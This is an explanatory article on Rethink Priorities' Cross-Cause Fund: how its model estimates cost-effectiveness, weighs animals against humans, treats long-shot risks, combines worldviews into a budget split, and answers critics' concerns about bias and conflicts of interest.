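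Anyone can give any amount to the Cross-Cause Fund. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, the fund aims to pass money on within eight weeks when a recipient has good uses ready. It holds some money back because the recommended amount for a recipient fund can be several times that recipient's current budget.

Donors who want more control can open a donor-advised fund, an account from which they propose grants to charities. Rethink Priorities runs these accounts with Charityvest, the charity that legally holds the money. Rethink Priorities recommends grants, and the donor can accept, change or veto them.

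### Estimating what a dollar achieves

For each fund, the researchers estimate what another dollar would achieve now, and how quickly that would fall as the fund received more. For health funds, they measure years of life saved, years of illness or disability averted, and income gains. For animal funds, they measure years of suffering averted in each species, and for catastrophic-risk funds, the expected years of life saved.

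The estimate for cage-free campaigns shows how much judgement this takes. When Rethink Priorities reported its first grants, Grilo asked Duffy where the figure came from. Duffy had combined two estimates for The Humane League, which campaigns against cages. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that the group's cage-free work helped 2 to 44 hens per dollar, with a best guess of 11. The group itself reported 2 hens per dollar for 2015 to 2024.

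Duffy multiplied the group's own figure by 6 to 15, to allow for hens leaving cages sooner than they otherwise would. She then cut it by 70%, because another dollar in 2026 probably achieves much less than the average dollar did in earlier years. That left 3.6 to 9 hens per dollar. Giving the two estimates equal weight produced about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

Duffy called the 70% cut a rough guess. Without it, the second estimate would be more than three times as high. She agreed with Grilo that the effect of the next dollar matters more than a past average, but she hadn't found good estimates of that effect. The exchange also revealed that the published document had wrongly given the top of the range as 22.

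### Moral weights

To compare hens with people, the researchers need moral weights, which say how much a given amount of animal welfare counts against human welfare. The model contains many worldviews, each with its own moral weights, attitude to risk and view of the future. Each worldview gives every fund a score. At launch, the score for one kind of benefit was:

score = moral weight × the sum, over six time periods, of (benefit in the period × weight on the period)

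Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* illustrates this with data from March 2026. For a given sum, GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 years of life in the first five years, then 910, 325 and 65 in the next three periods, which run to the hundredth year. One worldview gives a year of human life a moral weight of 1 and multiplies the four periods by 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70:

11,706 + (910 × 0.95) + (325 × 0.85) + (65 × 0.70) ≈ 12,900

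Benefits to health and income bring the fund's total score to about 20,000.

In another worldview from the same examples, which places a high value on animals, averting a year of chicken suffering is worth 0.4 of a year of human life. The weight is 0.3 for fish, 0.1 for shrimp and 0.05 for other invertebrates.

The public can try different weights in a short online quiz, the Donor Compass. Its lowest option for animals, apart from ignoring them, gives a shrimp 0.001 of a person's weight. Grilo thought the quiz should offer lower options. He considered it reasonable to scale the weights by neuron count, and shrimp have about a millionth as many neurons as people. A project that spared each of a million shrimp one year of suffering would be worth 100,000 years of human life at a weight of 0.1, 1,000 years at 0.001, and one year at a millionth.

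Marcus Davis, Rethink Priorities' chief executive, replied that the quiz had to stay simple and that people with detailed views should use its advanced mode. But the quiz leaves a large gap between zero and 0.001, and Grilo named William MacAskill as one of the people whose views he thought fell within that gap.

Rethink Priorities has since changed how the model handles doubt about whether animals can suffer. Each worldview now has separate numbers for the chance that an animal's welfare matters and for how much it matters if it does. Helping a chicken that has a 50% chance of suffering as much as a person has the same expected value as helping one that certainly suffers half as much, but only the first is a gamble. A donor who dislikes gambles may therefore treat the two cases differently.

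### Long shots and the far future

Funds that reduce extinction risk have enormous scores under any worldview that gives weight to future generations. In the March examples, their benefits after 500 years were about 10³² years of human life. The worldview used for the GiveWell calculation gave those years a tenth of their full weight, and Sentinel Bio still scored 1.12 × 10³¹. With a weight of one-billionth, it would have scored about 10²³, compared with GiveWell's 20,000.

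These numbers are based on the assumption that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. Duffy acknowledged that the risk might instead stay high or keep returning. At launch, five of the fund's 14 worldviews, which together had 30% of the total weight, excluded everything more than 100 years away. The far future dominates the scores under any other worldview, even one that gives it only a small positive weight.

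Attitudes to risk matter as much. One option in the model discounts the most optimistic results. It counts outcomes in full up to the 97.5th percentile, gives the 99th percentile 1% of its normal weight, and ignores everything from the 99.9th up.

Disregarding the best outcomes can turn a large positive score into a negative one. For example, a hypothetical project might have a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of good, a 2% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is 10 − 2 = 8 units, but a sceptic who disregards the best 1% of outcomes would score it at −2.

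| Fund | Score when the donor accepts long shots | Score when the donor distrusts them |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The AI fund scored only a tenth as high as the biosecurity fund even for a donor who accepts long shots, and it had by far the lowest score for a donor who doesn't. These results count against the view that AI safety obviously beats every other cause, but they are weak evidence against AI work. Rethink Priorities says the split between AI, biological and nuclear risk depends on very uncertain guesses about how much each contributes to extinction risk, and that it has less confidence in this part of the model than in the rest.

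### How AI changes the value of other work

The model also allows for the possibility that AI will make other charities' work less useful. At launch, it cut the score of every fund outside AI by 40%, a figure Davis chose after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies. He called it an approximation and hoped to replace it with a formal survey or a panel of experts.

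Chris Leong, a forum user, doubted that so much money should go to ordinary animal projects when AI was advancing so quickly. Davis answered that a 90% cut would barely change the animal share. AI would gain little, and the total for catastrophic risks would fall, because the cut also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work.

That is surprising at first, since moving from 40% to 90% cuts the value of every other fund to a sixth of what it was. Davis attributed it partly to attitudes to risk. Under a worldview that gives the AI fund a negative score, the fund gets no support however poor the alternatives become, so the larger cut can only increase its support under worldviews that favor long shots.

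Rethink Priorities later let users set a separate adjustment for each fund, which can exceed 1 if, for example, AI speeds up the fund's research. The model now accounts separately for the chance that extinction cuts a fund's work short.

### Combining ethical views

Once the funds have been scored under each worldview, the model combines the 14 sets of scores into one budget. Rethink Priorities assigns each worldview a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it believes that view. It then chooses a method for reaching a compromise between the views, and this choice alone can determine the budget.

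The simplest method gives each worldview a share of the money equal to the donor's credence in it. If a donor with $10 million has 80% credence in the view that donors should distrust long shots and 20% in the view that they should accept them, $8 million goes to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio.

A second method averages the scores and funds whatever comes out highest. Sentinel Bio then gets all $10 million, because its average score is still astronomical:

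(0.2 × 1.12 × 10³¹) − (0.8 × 5.18 × 10²⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰

On these scores, the view that accepts long shots would determine the whole budget until the donor's credence in it fell to about 4%. That seems a poor way to handle doubt, since a view the donor almost rejects can determine all the spending if its scores are large enough.

Rethink Priorities therefore favours bargaining methods. It treats the worldviews as delegates in a parliament who must agree on a split, an approach it had already used in its Moral Parliament tool. Nash bargaining, for example, selects the split that maximizes the product of the delegates' gains over what each would get without a deal, so a split that leaves any delegate with almost nothing scores poorly. The fund used nine methods at launch and later six. It assigns each method a credence and takes a weighted average of their results.

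The model ranks funds by adding up benefits and harms, which suits consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results, but fits some other ethical theories badly. Rethink Priorities describes its versions of these other theories as stand-ins for what they would recommend. One reader complained that the default inputs gave consequentialism 60% credence, far more than he would.

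### How one assumption changes the split

The model allocates the budget in steps and recalculates each fund's value after every step, because the best projects get money first. The split therefore also depends on the size of the budget. These results come from the March examples and are not the Cross-Cause Fund's recommendations.

| Assumptions | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Values people now and in the far future, accepts long shots | $10 million | 100% biosecurity |
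| Same view, larger budget | $100 million | 60% biosecurity, 40% nuclear |
| Same moral weights, distrusts long shots | $10 million | 100% GiveWell |
| 80% credence in distrusting long shots, each view spends its share | $10 million | 80% GiveWell, 20% biosecurity |
| Same credences, scores averaged | $10 million | 100% biosecurity |
| 40% credence in a view that values animals, 45% in accepting long shots, 15% in distrusting them | $100 million | 40% animals, 27% biosecurity, 18% nuclear, 15% GiveWell |

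In the last example, the money for animals includes $20 million for cage-free campaigns and $12 million for the EA Animal Welfare Fund.

### The recommended split and the first grants

The recommended split of 18 May 2026 gave 46% to animal welfare, with 13% going to the EA Animal Welfare Fund and 33% to the two programs at The Navigation Fund. One reader objected that animals were getting about 2.5 times as much as human welfare, and AI risk twice as much as public health. If he was describing the May split and by "AI risk" meant all catastrophic risks, his ratios would put global health at about 18% and catastrophic risks at about 36%.

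This split would be very different from Coefficient Giving's, where AI alone probably receives around 40% of the money committed in 2026. Rethink Priorities says animals do so well in its model because most beings that can plausibly suffer are animals, some projects help very large numbers of them cheaply, and the results are easier to observe than a lower risk of catastrophe. Animals don't get all the money because some worldviews give most weight to future people, others give animals little weight, and animal funds run out of excellent projects sooner than health funds do.

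Later in 2026 the fund paid out its first round, more than $700,000, following the split it recommended at the time. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* presented this as a first step, made while the model was still in progress. Applying the May percentages to $700,000 gives a rough idea of where the money went.

| Recipients | Approximate share | Estimated amount |
|---|---|---|
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 13% | $91,000 |
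| The Navigation Fund's two animal funds | 33% | $231,000 |
| Two global health funds | 18% | $130,000 |
| Three catastrophic-risk funds | 36% | $250,000 |

Rethink Priorities had calculated the split for a budget of $200 million, about 285 times the size of the first round. The model normally allocates money in steps of $2 million, so the entire round was about a third of one step. Rethink Priorities justifies this by treating each gift as part of the giving of a "megadonor", whose total giving affects how much good the next dollar does. That makes sense if other donors follow the same advice. If they don't, a fund of this size could give everything to its first choices without exhausting their best projects, and the main reason to spread the money would be disagreement between worldviews.

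### Do the researchers lean towards animals?

Nick Laing, who had criticized the change at 80,000 Hours, called the work impressive but worried about who had done it. He used the AI assistant Claude to rank the researchers' interests from their published work. By his account, half the team had been strong advocates for animal welfare, two had worked closely on Rethink Priorities' earlier project on moral weights, and none seemed to have a special interest in global health. He thought a more balanced team should build a model that involved perhaps hundreds of subjective choices.

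Davis said that every organization in the movement, including his own, was biased on this question, and that this was why his organization published its assumptions. He also said that Laing was wrong about the people involved. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had started out in global health research, and the health department had commented on the model. Davis chose some of the most important inputs, including the methods for combining worldviews. He had founded a global health charity, managed grants at the EA Animal Welfare Fund and helped to start AI projects.

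Laing had taken the names from the team page linked from the fund's website, and van Schoubroeck's role didn't seem to be listed anywhere. Laing found the response somewhat defensive. Davis apologized if the organization had seemed closed to criticism, and said people in all three causes had told him the team was biased against their cause.

Davis was right that a specific mistake would be better evidence of bias than a list of past jobs. He compared Laing's method to suspecting GiveWell of favouring malaria because it employs malaria experts. But Laing's concern is harder to dismiss than that one, because researchers can check estimates of malaria deaths against data, while nobody can measure a shrimp's moral weight. Rethink Priorities itself says that small changes in the weights for invertebrates can substantially shift the animal share. Having independent teams choose their own weights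 would be a better safeguard than a more balanced staff, and Davis said he wished other groups were doing this work.

### Ants and distant generations

Grilo's most persistent criticism was that the model leaves out some animals. Changing how farmers keep hens also changes how much feed the hens eat, and so how much land farmers use to grow it, which affects ants and termites in the soil. Grilo estimated that this effect could be much larger than the benefit to the hens, and he didn't know whether it would be good or bad.

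Duffy replied that Rethink Priorities had no framework for counting indirect effects like these fairly across all the funds. Grilo pointed out that the model does include effects more than 500 years away, which are also very uncertain. Laing agreed that this was inconsistent, though he would have left out both kinds of effect.

Duffy defended the difference by saying that researchers already had ways to model extinction risk and that people who work on it at least agree that preventing extinction would be good, whereas nobody knows whether the effects on soil animals are good or bad. That is a reason for the first version to include extinction risk and leave out soil animals, but it isn't evidence that the missing effects are small. Rethink Priorities planned to start adding indirect effects later in 2026.

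It also accepted that publishing exact percentages could give a false sense of precision. Many nearby splits are probably just as defensible, but a fund has to choose one. In May, Duffy promised a detailed analysis of how the result changes with the assumptions. After later revisions to the model, the fund's website still listed this analysis as in preparation, so donors have had to rely on worked examples and their own experiments. Even so, Rethink Priorities' *Donor Compass* recommends that most donors use the default split rather than one based on their own answers.

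### Staff, money and scale

The project team comes mostly from Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations team and Interdisciplinary Research Team. Researchers from the health, animal and AI departments advise it. Rethink Priorities charges no fee for running the fund, so separate donations have to pay for the research.

Rethink Priorities credits six years of support from individual donors for making the fund possible. Open Philanthropy's general grant for 2024 helped too.

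Rethink Priorities also gets income from the fund's recipients. It has received grants from Longview, the EA Animal Welfare Fund, The Navigation Fund and Coefficient Giving, which runs the Lead Exposure Action Fund. It has done paid research for GiveWell. Seven of the eight funds in the launch model therefore belong to organizations that have paid it. Former Rethink Priorities staff also work at Longview and the Lead Exposure Action Fund.

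Rethink Priorities discloses its financial ties and says that no outsider helped choose the funds. It could hardly avoid such ties in so small a field. Still, Rethink Priorities would find it uncomfortable to say publicly that a regular funder spends money badly.

Funds tied to one cause are much larger. EA Funds' *Animal Welfare Fund* reports more than $20 million in recommended grants, and Longview's AI fund paid out $11.1 million in its first months. At its 2025 pace, GiveWell grants $700,000 about every 15 hours. It has nearly 60 researchers working in teams on specific causes (GiveWell, 2026).

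Rethink Priorities defends the cost of its model by saying that, with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, even a 0.001% improvement could justify spending $1 million. That can't be right, because 0.001% of $500 million is only $5,000. To justify $1 million, the model would have to improve the use of a $200 million budget by 0.5%, which still seems achievable. For a $700,000 round, it would have to make the grants do about 2.4 times as much good.

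### Other attempts to compare causes

Laing and Davis agreed in May 2026 that Rethink Priorities was largely alone in building models of this kind. The new research group at the London School of Economics works on the philosophy behind such choices but doesn't recommend how to split money between funds.

Another charity research group, SoGive, has published a tool that helps major donors compare causes. SoGive found that most people's moral weights would lead them to give heavily to animal causes, such as ending factory farming, but that most donors weren't ready to accept this. It therefore set the tool's weights as a compromise between those it thought correct in theory and those donors would use.
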